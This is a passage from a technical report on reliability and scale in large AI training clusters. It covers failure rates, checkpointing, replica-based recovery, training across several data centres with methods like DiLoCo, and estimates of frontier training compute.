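Salpekar and colleagues describe the 18-minute figure both as an estimate and as production data. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier projection of 0.23 hours for 131,072 GPUs, which also works out to 18 minutes for 100,000 GPUs. The two figures may therefore have the same origin. Meta's own 32,000-GPU job suggests a failure rate about a third as high.

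The estimate for network links is probably too pessimistic. Patel and Nishball assumed that each of 100,000 links lasts five years on average, which implies a link failure about every 26 minutes. In the Llama 3.1 run, switches, cables and network cards caused only 42 interruptions. At that rate, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have a network failure about every five hours.

### Checkpoints

The basic protection is a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's parameters and their running averages. After a failure, the job returns to the last checkpoint and repeats the work done since.

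Saving too often wastes time on pauses, and saving too rarely means repeating more work. Suppose a run pauses for *s* seconds to save, does so every *T* seconds, and fails every *M* seconds on average. It spends a share *s* ÷ *T* of its time saving. A failure falls, on average, halfway between two checkpoints, so repeated work takes a share *T* ÷ 2*M*. The sum is smallest when

***T* = √(2 × *s* × *M*).**

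With a failure every 30.4 minutes (1,824 seconds) and an assumed pause of 10 seconds, the best interval is

√(2 × 10 × 1,824) ≈ 191 seconds.

The table compares this with a cluster the size of the one that trained Llama 3.1. The assumed restart time is 10 minutes in both cases.

| | 16,384 GPUs | 100,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Time between failures | 186 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Best checkpoint interval | 7.9 minutes | 3.2 minutes |
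| Time spent saving | 2% | 5% |
| Time spent repeating work | 2% | 5% |
| Time spent restarting | 5% | 33% |
| Total loss | about 10% | about 40% |

The result for the smaller cluster is close to Meta's experience with Llama 3.1, where over 90% of the time went into useful training. On the larger cluster, faster saving would help only a little. Cutting the pause for each save to 1 second would reduce the time lost to saving and repeated work to about 3% in total, but restarts would still take up a third of the time.

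Restarts also get slower as clusters grow. Salpekar and colleagues measured the stages:

- Getting replacement servers took up to five minutes if the job returned all its GPUs and asked for a new set. Keeping a few GPUs on standby made this much faster.
- Connecting the GPUs took 17 seconds with 16,000 of them and about 200 seconds with 98,000.
- Loading the software and the checkpoint took about the same time at every size.
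- The first training step could take several minutes, compared with about 20 seconds for a normal one.

Meta had already sped up the connection stage. With NVIDIA's standard software, this stage took more than four minutes on 96,000 GPUs, partly because each GPU had to contact a single coordinator in turn. Si and colleagues cut the time needed to create the first communication group by a factor of up to 11.

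### Spare servers and copies in memory

ByteDance reduces restart time by keeping spare servers switched on, tested and loaded with the right software. It estimates each server's daily chance of failure, then uses a binomial distribution to find how many spares would be enough on 99% of days. At the Llama 3.1 failure rate, a cluster of 12,500 servers would have about 47 failures a day and would need 64 spares to meet that target.

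That is only 0.5% of the cluster, but repairs often take longer than a day. *How Much Do GPU Clusters Really Cost?* (Nanos, Shan and Cheang, 2026) reports that experienced cloud providers keep 2% to 6% of their servers as spares. Some failures don't need a spare. In 19 large ByteDance jobs, 23% of failures went away when the company restarted the job on the same machines.

ByteDance also saves a checkpoint at every step. Each GPU copies its state to the server's ordinary memory while training continues, and sends a second copy to another server during gaps in network traffic. This slows training by less than 0.9%, according to Wan and colleagues. Training then loses at most about one step of work in a failure, whereas checkpoints in remote storage are typically saved every 30 minutes or 100 steps. With these and other measures, a three-month run on 9,600 GPUs spent up to 97% of its time on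 productive training.

A spare server can also copy the current state directly from a healthy GPU. Patel and Nishball estimate that copying an H100's entire memory over the network takes about 1.6 seconds. In their example of 100,000 GPUs with two-second steps, this limits the lost work to about 4 GPU-days, compared with up to 229 if the last checkpoint is 99 steps old. They reported in 2024 that most leading AI companies used this method.

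A failed GPU's state can be recovered from a healthy GPU only if that GPU holds the same state. To save memory, many training systems divide the parameters and running averages among all the GPUs, so that no part exists twice. Meta had to give up some of this memory saving before it could recover from healthy copies.

Kim and colleagues keep the training state on the failed machine, where a standby process on the same GPUs takes over if the first one crashes. On up to 72 A100s, their system was 3.6 to 6.5 times as fast as the best checkpoint systems they tested. In a simulation of 131,072 GPUs, it kept productive time above 95%. It only helps when the hardware still works after the crash.

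### Slow chips and hidden errors

A chip that slows down can delay a training job more than one that fails, because the job keeps running and nobody replaces the chip. In *Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis*, Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025) studied 3,079 ByteDance jobs from early 2024, each with at least 128 GPUs. They used records of how long each operation took to simulate how fast each job would have run if equivalent operations had all taken the same time.

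"Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis" found that 42.5% of the ByteDance training jobs it studied took at least 10% longer than they should have, and that slow workers wasted 10.4% of all GPU-hours. Faulty machines caused more than half of the delay in only 1.7% of the slow jobs, but those jobs took about three times as long as they should have.

Uneven division of the work was much more common. The last stage of a pipeline does an extra calculation, and this explained most of the delay in 39% of the jobs. Differences in the length of training texts affected another 21%. Part of the work on a text grows with the square of its length, so that part takes 32 times as long for one text of 32,000 tokens as for 32 texts of 1,000 tokens.

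Lin and colleagues found no clear link between a job's size and its slowdown, perhaps because engineers watched the largest jobs most closely. Only 3.6% of the jobs used 5,000 GPUs or more, so the study is weak evidence about clusters of 100,000 GPUs.

Network faults can also slow a job without stopping it. *MCCL* (2026) cites an average of 72 minutes for slowdowns caused by congestion, enough time for hundreds of training steps as long as Llama 3.1's.

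Other faults give no clear signal. A job may hang, and standard software can take 30 or 60 minutes to time out. When this happens, ByteDance compares what all the processes are doing, looks for the few that differ from the majority, and removes the whole group of servers they belong to. This discards some healthy machines but lets the rest resume training sooner.

The hardest faults to find occur when a chip calculates wrongly without reporting an error. In Meta's 32,000-GPU job, such faults on seven servers caused 37 interruptions, and some investigations took days. ByteDance narrows the search by running a small version of the job on separate groups of servers, then regrouping the servers and repeating the test. With 24 servers in groups of four, the groups that fail in the two tests share only one server, which is the faulty one.

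### Training on without the failed GPUs

Meta's solution for 100,000 GPUs is to divide the cluster into replicas, groups of thousands of GPUs that each hold a complete copy of the model. A failure then stops only one replica. Si and colleagues described the communication software in 2025, with groups of about 4,000 GPUs, and Salpekar and colleagues published the full training system in 2026. It works like this:

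1. The healthy replicas notice that a gradient exchange has gone unanswered for 60 seconds.
2. They remove the failed replica from the all-reduce, repeat the step if necessary and go on training.
3. The failed replica gets a replacement server and restarts.
4. It copies the latest state from healthy replicas while they work on the next step.
5. At the end of that step, it contributes zeros in place of gradients. It receives the same total as the others and makes the same update, so all the replicas are identical again.

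Standard communication software can't change the list of participants during a job. In Meta's version, CPUs manage the connections and the list of participants, while the GPUs move and add the data. In tests, this version was about as fast as NVIDIA's software.

Meta tested the system on 98,304 H100s in four buildings, divided into 12 replicas. Each GPU achieved about 450 teraFLOP/s, the same as without the system. After Meta deliberately stopped one replica, the other 11 continued at the same speed per GPU.

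Salpekar and colleagues estimate that the system would raise productive time from 44% to 80%. With ordinary recovery, a 10-minute restart every 18 minutes leaves 8 minutes for training. With the new system, they count 3 minutes of complete stoppage and 7 minutes with 11 of the 12 replicas:

(8 + 7 × 11/12) ÷ 18 ≈ 80%.

The 80% figure is a projection. The same calculation gives about 72% with the stoppages Meta measured in its test. Training stopped for about three minutes when the replica failed and for another 100 seconds when it returned. A software bug and a device that smooths changes in power use caused 90 seconds of that time. Meta had since found solutions to both but had not repeated the test.

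The gain also depends on how often the cluster fails. The next table keeps Meta's assumptions about recovery and changes only the failure rate.

| Time between failures | Productive time, ordinary restart | Productive time, 12 replicas |
|---|---|---|
| 18 minutes | 44% | 80% |
| 30 minutes | 67% | 88% |
| 50 minutes | 80% | 93% |

The 44% figure makes ordinary restarts look better than they are because it leaves out repeated work. Meta's system saves a checkpoint to permanent storage every 100 steps, or about every 33 minutes. If the whole job had to return to the last checkpoint after each failure, and failures came every 18 minutes on average, only about one attempt in six would reach the next checkpoint. With 200,000 GPUs, the average time between failures would be 9 minutes, less than the time needed to restart.

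Smaller replicas would lose fewer GPUs at each failure, but every replica needs enough memory to hold the whole model. Meta settled on 10 to 20 replicas. If a 100,000-GPU cluster keeps 4% of its GPUs in reserve and the rest are productive 80% of the time, the cluster does the work of about 77,000 GPUs that never fail.

Losing a replica also temporarily shrinks the batch, which could affect the finished model. Meta tested this with small models on 256 GPUs, stopping up to three replicas at a time. Progress fluctuated, but the final results were about the same as in an undisturbed run. Making smaller updates while replicas were missing reduced the fluctuations. Nobody has published such a comparison for a full run on 100,000 GPUs.

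Other developers use related methods. Salpekar and colleagues quote Google as saying that its Gemini training continues with fewer chips after a local failure. Meta offers TorchFT, an open-source program, but it slowed training by more than 10% in early tests by Nanos and colleagues because gradients between replicas travelled over a slower network. *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a system that still restarts the whole job when a training process fails. In one large deployment, the system recovered from 89 of 99 recorded failures without human help.

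### Are GB200 racks less reliable?

The 72 GPUs in a GB200 rack, the type used at Fairwater Atlanta and Colossus 2, share switches and copper connections, so one fault can affect all of them. CoreWeave's *Building for What's Next* describes the unit of failure as shifting from a single server to the entire rack.

If GB200s failed as often as the H100s in the Llama 3.1 run, an eight-GPU server would have a failure every 264 days and a 72-GPU rack every 29 days. If each repair took the whole unit out of service for a day, 0.4% of the servers but 3.4% of the racks would be down at any given time.

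In August 2025, *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, 2025) reported that the copper connections in GB200 racks remained unreliable even after long testing, and that operators lacked good tools for finding faults. No company had yet completed a large training run on the racks.

That changed within six months. SolaScript's *Inside NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72* (2026) reports that OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, on GB200 racks. This shows that the racks can be used to train a leading model, but not how many GPUs OpenAI used or how often they failed.

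Public failure data for Blackwell chips is still scarce. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) covers 504 B200 GPUs over 55 days, in a cluster without the 72-GPU racks. Faults in the NVLink connections between GPUs caused 5 of 17 failures, or 29%, compared with 1.7% in an older dataset from other clusters. The sample is small and includes only faults that the GPU's own software reports. *Beam Model Technical Report* attributes most of its NVLink faults to the switches.

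CoreWeave, which rents out GB200 racks, claims 99% uptime per rack. At that rate, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have about 14 of its 1,390 racks out of service at any time. If racks fail independently, the chance that all of them are working at once is less than one in a million. A job on that many GPUs therefore needs spare racks or software that can continue without the missing ones.

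## Can several sites do the work of one?

Several sites can train one model synchronously if the links between them are fast and each training step is long enough for them to exchange updates. Google has trained at least two of its leading models across several data centres, though the buildings may have been close together. The best-documented runs over hundreds of kilometres were tests or involved much smaller models.

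### What companies have done

Google trained Gemini Ultra, the largest of its first Gemini models, on TPU v4 chips in several data centres. *Gemini* (2023) reports that Google kept each copy of the model within a SuperPod, a large group of TPUs with fast direct links, and used data parallelism between SuperPods. Only gradients had to travel between data centres, and the network was fast enough to exchange them at every step. The number of sites and the distance between them are unclear, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*.

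Google used the same method for Gemini 2.5. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes a synchronous run on several pods of 8,960 TPU v5p chips each, again in multiple data centres. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) puts the run's goodput, the share of normal training speed left after failures and recovery, at 93%. The first Gemini run reached 97% at a smaller scale. Neither figure shows how much distance slows training, because goodput does not count the time chips spend waiting for gradients in a normal step as lost.

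Both were full training runs of leading models, but a "data centre" can be a single building. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* (October 2025) estimates that Gemini 2.5 was trained on 2 to 20 pods, or 18,000 to 179,000 chips. Epoch AI suspects the chips were in two to four neighbouring buildings, perhaps all on Google's New Albany campus. If so, the run took place on one site.

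Google also has groups of campuses close enough to work together. Its campuses in Council Bluffs, Iowa, and in Omaha and Papillion, Nebraska, are about 15 miles apart, and a fourth in Lincoln is about 50 miles away. In 2024, Patel and colleagues expected these four campuses to form a gigawatt-scale training cluster by 2026, and three more around Columbus, Ohio, to reach a gigawatt by the end of 2025. They reported that Google's MegaScaler software could already split a synchronous training run across campuses in the same region.

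Distance is hardly an obstacle within these groups. A signal in optical fibre takes about 0.2 milliseconds to travel 15 miles and back, and about 0.8 milliseconds to travel 50 miles and back, while a training step can last several seconds. By Epoch AI's estimates, Papillion and Omaha together had about 166,000 H100-equivalents in November 2024, more than any single site at the time. A ranking of single sites may understate what Google could use for one run, although the forecasts for these groups are not evidence that Google ever combined sites in this way.

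Longer distances are also possible. Epoch AI reports that in May 2025 NVIDIA tested data parallelism on a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 km apart.

Microsoft has built a permanent network connecting its Fairwater sites in Atlanta and Wisconsin, which are roughly 700 miles apart according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?*, and it plans to add others. Microsoft says the sites will train models together and the network should eventually support models with hundreds of trillions of parameters. Mark Russinovich, Azure's chief technology officer, said that training now needs several data centres, and that nobody else had yet reached the scale where training across regions becomes necessary. But Microsoft did not name any model it had trained across the two sites.

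| Case | Distance | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra | Unknown | Full frontier run |
| Gemini 2.5 | Probably neighbouring buildings | Full frontier run |
| Google's Iowa and Nebraska campuses | 15 to 50 miles | Real campuses; gigawatt-scale joint training was a forecast |
| Google's Ohio campuses | Around Columbus | Real campuses; gigawatt-scale joint training was a forecast |
| NVIDIA's 340-billion-parameter model | 1,000 km | Test |
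| Microsoft's Fairwater sites | About 700 miles | Working network; joint training announced as its purpose |

### A 10-gigawatt cluster on 23 sites

Epoch AI worked out whether this approach could extend to a cluster far larger than any that exists. Epoch's design uses 10 GW of facility power, enough for about 51,000 GB200 racks with 3.7 million GPUs. They equal about 9.3 million H100s, more than six times the latest estimate for Colossus 2.

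The power would come from spare capacity at 23 gas-fired plants in the eastern United States, each with roughly 300 to 800 MW available. A 4,800 km fibre ring would link data centres near the plants. Training would use data parallelism between the sites.

The imagined model has 72 trillion parameters, of which 4 trillion are active for each token, and trains on 2,000 trillion tokens. This takes about 5 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP, or 100 days at 30% utilisation. With 1.1 billion tokens per batch, the run has

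2,000 × 10<sup>12</sup> ÷ 1.1 × 10<sup>9</sup> ≈ 1.8 million steps,

so each step lasts about 4.8 seconds. Epoch AI set a limit of 250 milliseconds for the exchange between sites, about 5% of a step. Even if the chips did nothing else during the exchange, the run would take only five extra days.

The time for the exchange has two main parts. Light in fibre takes about 5 microseconds per kilometre, or 24 milliseconds for the whole ring. The gradients take longer. At 16 bits for each of 72 trillion parameters, every link has to carry about 1.15 petabits in each direction. At 6 petabits per second (Pb/s), the total time is

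1.15 ÷ 6 seconds + 24 milliseconds ≈ 220 milliseconds.

A 6 Pb/s link has 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a transatlantic cable, but it would cost little compared with the data centres it connects. Epoch AI estimates $290 million for laying the cable and $120 million for switches. Together, that $410 million is less than 1% of the $90 billion needed to build the data centres, and the GPU racks would cost another $150 billion.

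This estimate is probably too low. Each link would carry about 7,500 channels of 800 Gb/s, and each channel needs a long-distance transceiver at both ends. That makes about 345,000 transceivers, which are missing from Epoch AI's list of costs. At an assumed price of $10,000 each, they would raise the network's cost to about 4% of the cost of construction.

Microsoft's spending also suggests a higher figure. The company has signed fibre deals worth more than $10 billion, according to Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, quoted in Transformer. Those deals may cover much more than training, but even $10 billion would be only 11% of the construction cost in Epoch AI's design, or 4% if the GPU racks are included. A developer could therefore afford the network even if its estimated price were much too low.

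Building it could still take a long time. The design needs about 240 fibres along the whole ring, or 720,000 miles of individual fibre. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) reports that the company added over 120,000 "fiber miles" across the United States in a year. If that figure counts each fibre separately, as is usual, it is about a sixth of what the design needs.

### The batch size carries the result

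The design works mainly because its batches are so large, at 1.1 billion tokens each. Epoch AI extrapolated that figure from Bergsma and colleagues' finding that the critical batch size grows with the amount of training data. By comparison, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 used at most 63 million tokens per batch, and Khona and colleagues tested newer optimisers with batches of up to 100 million.

Smaller batches mean more steps and therefore more exchanges. The table is based on the same 100 days of computing and 220-millisecond exchange, and on the assumption that the two never overlap.

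| Tokens per batch | Steps | Computing time per step | Length of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 billion | 1.8 million | 4.8 seconds | 105 days |
| 100 million | 20 million | 0.43 seconds | 151 days |
| 63 million | 32 million | 0.27 seconds | 181 days |

With 100 million tokens per batch, extra fibre could not keep the delay below 5%, because that would allow only 22 milliseconds, less than light needs to go around the ring. The chips could do most of the exchange during the backward pass, but that would leave little spare time if a link were slow.

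A single site of this size would also struggle with small batches. A batch of 100 million tokens spread over 3.7 million GPUs gives each one only about 27 tokens per step, compared with 300 in Epoch AI's design. Much of the difficulty therefore comes from the number of chips, whether or not they are on one campus. If 1.1 billion tokens is the critical batch size as Bergsma and colleagues define it, the run would need twice the minimum number of tokens.

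Some of Epoch AI's other assumptions are cautious. It treats the entire run as pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, although developers would probably spend much of the compute on work that is easier to distribute. It also assumes they would use existing hardware. However, it assumes that developers have already solved how to coordinate the chips within each site.

The 23 plants have a combined spare capacity of 10.03 GW, so losing any one of them would leave the design short of power. Epoch AI itself doubts that these particular plants would have that much to offer, and uses them to illustrate what companies might find nearby.

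### Synchronising less often

With slower links, sites can exchange results less often. Patel and colleagues expected developers to synchronise frequently within a campus, less often within a region and least often between regions. The best-known method of this kind is DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication), from Google DeepMind:

1. All sites start with the same parameters.
2. Each site trains its own copy on different data for many steps, using an ordinary optimiser such as AdamW.
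3. The sites calculate how far each copy has moved from the starting point and average these changes.
4. A second optimiser treats the average as a gradient and uses it to update the shared parameters. The cycle then starts again.

If *θ* is the shared starting point, *θ<sub>m</sub>* the parameters at site *m* after its local steps, and *M* the number of sites, the averaged change is

**Δ = (1 ÷ *M*) × Σ (*θ* − *θ<sub>m</sub>*).**

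The second optimiser usually has momentum, meaning it carries over part of the previous update. In the DiLoCo experiments, this gave much better models than simply averaging the copies.

With 500 local steps between exchanges, the sites send 500 times less data in total. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) reports only a small loss of quality at that interval. But the links still have to carry a large burst of data at each exchange. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, divides the parameters into fragments and sends them at different times while training continues.

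DiLoCo needs more compute than ordinary training to get the same result, because the copies drift apart between exchanges, and the extra compute grows with the number of copies. According to Epoch AI, going from one copy to eight has the same effect as dividing the training compute by 1.5, and 10,000 copies might require six times as much compute as centralised training. *INTELLECT-1 Release* describes an experiment in which the start-up Prime Intellect trained a model of 1.1 billion parameters on four nodes that exchanged results every 125 steps. The run needed 20% more compute to match a single cluster.

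On the same curve, a run on 23 sites would need about 1.8 times the compute. Synchronising at every step over Epoch AI's fibre ring would make the run only 5% longer. If the curve holds for large models, a company that can afford the fibre and use the very large batches has little reason to accept DiLoCo's compute penalty.

Newer results suggest that splitting training among groups of chips may not make models noticeably worse. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary data parallelism with a new version that used eight groups of chips. The two methods gave similar benchmark scores for models with up to 9 billion parameters. A 5-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens averaged 69.8% on text tests with the new method and 70.1% with the old one. Scores from conventional runs with different simulated failure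 rates varied by as much. But benchmark scores are a coarse measure and could hide a moderate loss of compute efficiency.

The new version also does not require all groups to stay synchronized. Each group sends fragments of its model to a central program that runs on CPUs. The program waits briefly for late fragments, then combines those it has received, giving more weight to groups that have processed more tokens, and a group that fails catches up later.

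Douillard and colleagues simulated failures in a cluster of 1.2 million chips. With the chips split into eight independent groups, goodput was 88%, compared with 58% for a conventional system that can continue without failed chips. A chart for general readers in *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) instead compares the 88% with 27%, the result for a system that cannot continue without them. Each simulated chip failed once a year on average, while Meta's log for Llama 3.1 implies one failure per GPU every 5.8 years, so the gain would be smaller at realistic failure rates.

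DeepMind also trained a model with 12 billion parameters across four regions of the United States over links of 2 to 5 Gb/s. Douillard reports that this was more than 20 times as fast as conventional synchronisation. DiLoCo has a large advantage on such slow links because it needs far less bandwidth. In a simulation with eight data centres, it needed 0.84 Gb/s, while conventional training needed 198 Gb/s. A company with dedicated fibre would gain much less from DiLoCo.

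### The largest runs with DiLoCo and its successors

The largest completed run of this type with published details trained the model Covenant-72B over ordinary internet connections (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, *Covenant-72B*, 2026). Up to 20 participants contributed at a time, each with at least eight B200 GPUs. They alternated between training for 20 minutes (30 local steps) and exchanging results for about 70 seconds, so the GPUs were computing about 94.5% of the time.

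Heavy compression kept the exchange short. Each participant sent only the 64 largest changes from every block of 4,096 values, in 2-bit form, and saved the rest to add to later rounds. This reduced the data sent by a factor of more than 146.

Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B from 2023. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, Covenant-72B scored 80.6% and Llama 2 scored 84.3%. The models learned from different data, so comparing their scores cannot isolate the training method's effect on performance. Clark (2026) judged in *ImportAI 449* that people would have been pleased with such a model in 2023 or 2024.

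| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Chips | Training compute (FLOP) | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | Up to 112 H100s | 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> | Complete |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | About 160 B200s | 4.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> | Complete |
| Orion-100B | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 48 A100s | 6.6 × 10<sup>20</sup> | Two-day test |

Orion-100B has the most parameters but was trained with only about 1/700 of the compute used for Covenant-72B. Cruz describes the run in *Orion-100B* as a test of whether the system worked. The run used a 16-stage pipeline over the internet, with one GPU per stage, and compressed the data sent between stages 64-fold. Three copies of the pipeline synchronised about every ten steps, as in DiLoCo. Training was about 65% as fast as on GPUs in one place.

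All of these runs are far smaller than those of the leading companies. Covenant-72B used about a thousandth of the compute that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4, xAI's leading model of 2025. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo*, which lets the copies agree only approximately, tested models with up to about a billion parameters. Epoch AI thinks much larger runs over the internet are technically feasible, but doubts that their organisers can assemble enough chips to reach the frontier this decade.

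Reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trying tasks and receiving scores, is easier to distribute. Most of the work is generating answers, which sites can do with a copy of the model that is a few updates old. Prime Intellect used more than 800 nodes this way to train a 32-billion-parameter model. Microsoft says the jobs its network can share between sites include reinforcement learning and generating synthetic training data. Its Fairwater sites could therefore be used to train the same model without ever training it synchronously.

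### Long-distance networks in late 2026

Network engineers now call links between data centres "scale-across". An Oracle engineer quoted in RCR Wireless' *Scale-up, scale-out, scale-across take centerstage at OFC* (2026) said the term could cover distances from 10 km to thousands of kilometres. He also warned that older standards for link errors are far too loose for networks with millions of links.

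Equipment makers are still developing products for the longest distances. In June 2026, Marvell was developing links for data centres thousands of kilometres apart and planned to send out samples later that year (Shilov, 2026, *Marvell details vision of optically-interconnected data centers spanning across thousands of kilometers*). Shorter links are already in use. *Scale-across AI*, a November case study by the supplier, DriveNets, describes how the cloud company WhiteFiber joined two data centres 83 km apart into one cluster.

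Large technology companies are working on the same problem. In *OCP Summit 2026*, Meta's Sunkad and Baldonado (2026) presented equipment for networks within and between data centres, including a switch with a capacity of 102.4 terabits per second. That is twice the capacity of the switches in Epoch AI's design, which would need half as many if it used the new switch. In November, Shilov (2026) wrote in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* that Google, Cisco and Marvell aim to connect clusters across regions because of limits on power and cooling.

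Networks inside data centres are improving too, which favours large single sites. Google's Virgo network, announced in April 2026, connects up to 134,000 of its newest TPUs at full speed, compared with 3,072 GPUs in a Meta Llama 3 pod. *AIデータセンターの設計を変革 「Virgo Network」をGoogle Cloudが発表* (三木, 2026), an article in a Japanese trade publication, adds that optical switches can join several such networks into a cluster of more than a million TPUs. If part of the network fails, training continues with slightly less bandwidth.

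### Why companies still prefer one site

A single site is simpler to run. Training across several sites complicates checkpoints, scheduling and synchronisation, and every long-distance link is another thing that can fail. The owner also needs permits for cables across several states and has to find skilled workers for each site.

Using a single site also leaves a developer free to change its training method. Any method that works across several sites will also work on one, but a new method that needs more communication could make a scattered cluster much less useful.

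The main reason to use several sites is power. Epoch AI cites an estimate that the US grid could supply 76 GW to new data centres if those centres drew less power for about 22 hours a year. That capacity is scattered, and a utility may hesitate to build for one enormous customer that could go bankrupt. Requests to connect more than 200 MW take over 55 months. Even the highest-capacity US transmission corridors carry only 6 to 7 GW over long distances, so a 10 GW campus would need major new lines or its own power plants.

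Generating power on site avoids some of these delays. When Epoch AI published its design, it knew of no planned AI data centre with more than a gigawatt of off-grid generation. By mid-2026 the power plant at Colossus 2 could support about 900 MW of computing equipment, so the limit on generating power on site may be higher than it seemed.

Epoch AI expected companies to build the largest sites they could power and link several only if they had no better option. The record up to late 2026 is consistent with this. The largest single site has about 1.2 GW of IT power, roughly a sixth of the IT power in the 10 GW design. Developers have kept enlarging single campuses while building networks to connect them.

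## What does the growth imply for forecasts of training compute?

The largest site in late 2026 could perform about 9 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP in 100 days, roughly 400 times the training compute of GPT-4. Developers usually use only a fraction of such capacity for a single run. The largest publicly known run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Forecasts have been fairly accurate for the size of the largest site but much too high for the compute of the largest run.

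### From a cluster to a possible run

The table shows the product of the four factors of training compute for three clusters: the estimated GPT-4 cluster, Colossus 1 at its launch size, and a hypothetical site with GB200s equivalent to a million H100s.

| | GPT-4 cluster | 100,000 H100s | One million H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 20,000 A100s | 100,000 H100s | 395,000 GB200 GPUs |
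| Peak per chip (FLOP/s) | 3.1 × 10<sup>14</sup> (16-bit) | 1.98 × 10<sup>15</sup> (8-bit) | 5.0 × 10<sup>15</sup> (8-bit) |
| Utilisation | 42% | 35% | 35% |
| Length of run | 95 days (8.2 million seconds) | 100 days (8.6 million seconds) | 100 days (8.6 million seconds) |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 6.0 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 6.0 × 10<sup>27</sup> |
| Time to repeat the GPT-4 run | 95 days | 3.6 days | 9 hours |

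The second cluster has five times as many chips as the first but could perform 28 times as much computation in one run, mostly because the peak rate per chip is 6.4 times as high.

A 100-day run on 100,000 H100s could use 2.7 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP or 2.5 times as much, depending on the number format, utilisation, and capacity lost to failures and spare servers. At the 400 teraFLOP/s per chip that Meta achieved in 16-bit numbers with Llama 3.1, the run would use 3.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. If failures and spare servers also reduced the cluster to the equivalent of 77,000 chips that never fail, it would use 2.7 × 10<sup>26</sup>. With 8-bit numbers, 40% utilisation and no stoppages, it would use 6.8 × 10<sup>26</sup>.

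### How much of a cluster goes into one run?

Pilz and colleagues compared the largest company-owned systems with the largest training runs from 2019 to 2025. They calculated the peak performance each run needed by dividing its compute by its length and assuming 40% utilisation. The largest systems consistently had about ten times that performance.

The required performance grew 3.4-fold a year and the leading systems' performance grew 3.0-fold, a difference that was not statistically significant. The gap therefore stayed about the same over six years, although the systems became hundreds of times faster.

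A factor of ten probably overstates how many chips were not used in the main run. Pilz and colleagues rated each system by its speed in the fastest number format its chips supported, so a developer that trained in 16-bit numbers on H100s would have seemed to need only half the chips it used. The researchers also had to estimate the length of some runs from the general trend.

Public data on individual training runs is sparse and has become sparser as clusters have grown. Epoch AI identifies Grok 3, from February 2025, as the first model in its data to exceed 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. In July 2026, it still listed Grok 4, then a year old, as the largest known run.

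The compute used to train OpenAI's models did not grow in step with its clusters. Each full generation of GPT had used about 100 times as much training compute as the one before, but Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 very likely used less than GPT-4.5, which was released six months earlier. Most of the best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute.

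The most surprising disclosure came from Anthropic, which said in December 2026 that its frontier models mostly used no more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, including reinforcement learning, and in many cases considerably less, according to the LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). A reply to the post points out that the statement covers only most of the Claude models released in 2026, so the largest ones, Mythos and Fable, may have used more.

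For those larger models there are only outside guesses. A comment on *My picture of the present in AI* suggests about 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP for Mythos and for an OpenAI model code-named Spud. It assumes that each company devoted 300 MW, enough for 200,000 H100s or 300,000 Trainium2 chips, to a three-month run in 8-bit numbers at 40% utilisation:

4 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP/s × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10<sup>6</sup> seconds ≈ 1.2 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP.

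| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | About 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 20,000–25,000 A100s |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 16,384 H100s |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | Over 10<sup>26</sup> | Up to 100,000 H100s |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | More than GPT-5 | Unknown; reportedly on several sites |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | About 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> | Up to 200,000 H100s and H200s |
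| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Less than GPT-4.5 | Unknown |
| Most Claude models | 2026 | At most 10<sup>26</sup> | Unknown |
| Mythos and Spud | 2026 | About 10<sup>27</sup> (a guess) | Equivalent to 200,000 H100s (a guess) |

xAI used far more of its capacity than a tenth. At 35% utilisation in 8-bit numbers, all 200,000 chips at Colossus 1 would have needed 42 days for Grok 4. At Meta's 16-bit rate they would have needed 72 days. Either way, one model took up most of the largest NVIDIA site in the world for weeks, or a smaller part of it for months.

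Anthropic is at the other extreme. At its December 2025 size and 35% utilisation, the New Carlisle campus could perform 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in about three and a half days, and 28 times as much in 100 days.

Guesses based on cluster size can therefore be much too high. A comment on *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* estimated that the best models of late 2025, probably including Claude Opus 4.5, were the right size for 10 to 25 times GPT-4's compute, or 2 to 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. After Anthropic's statement, the reply to backslashN estimated that Opus 4.5 to 4.8 probably used less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. The guess for Mythos relies on the same kind of reasoning, so it should have a wide margin of error.

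### Where the rest of the compute goes

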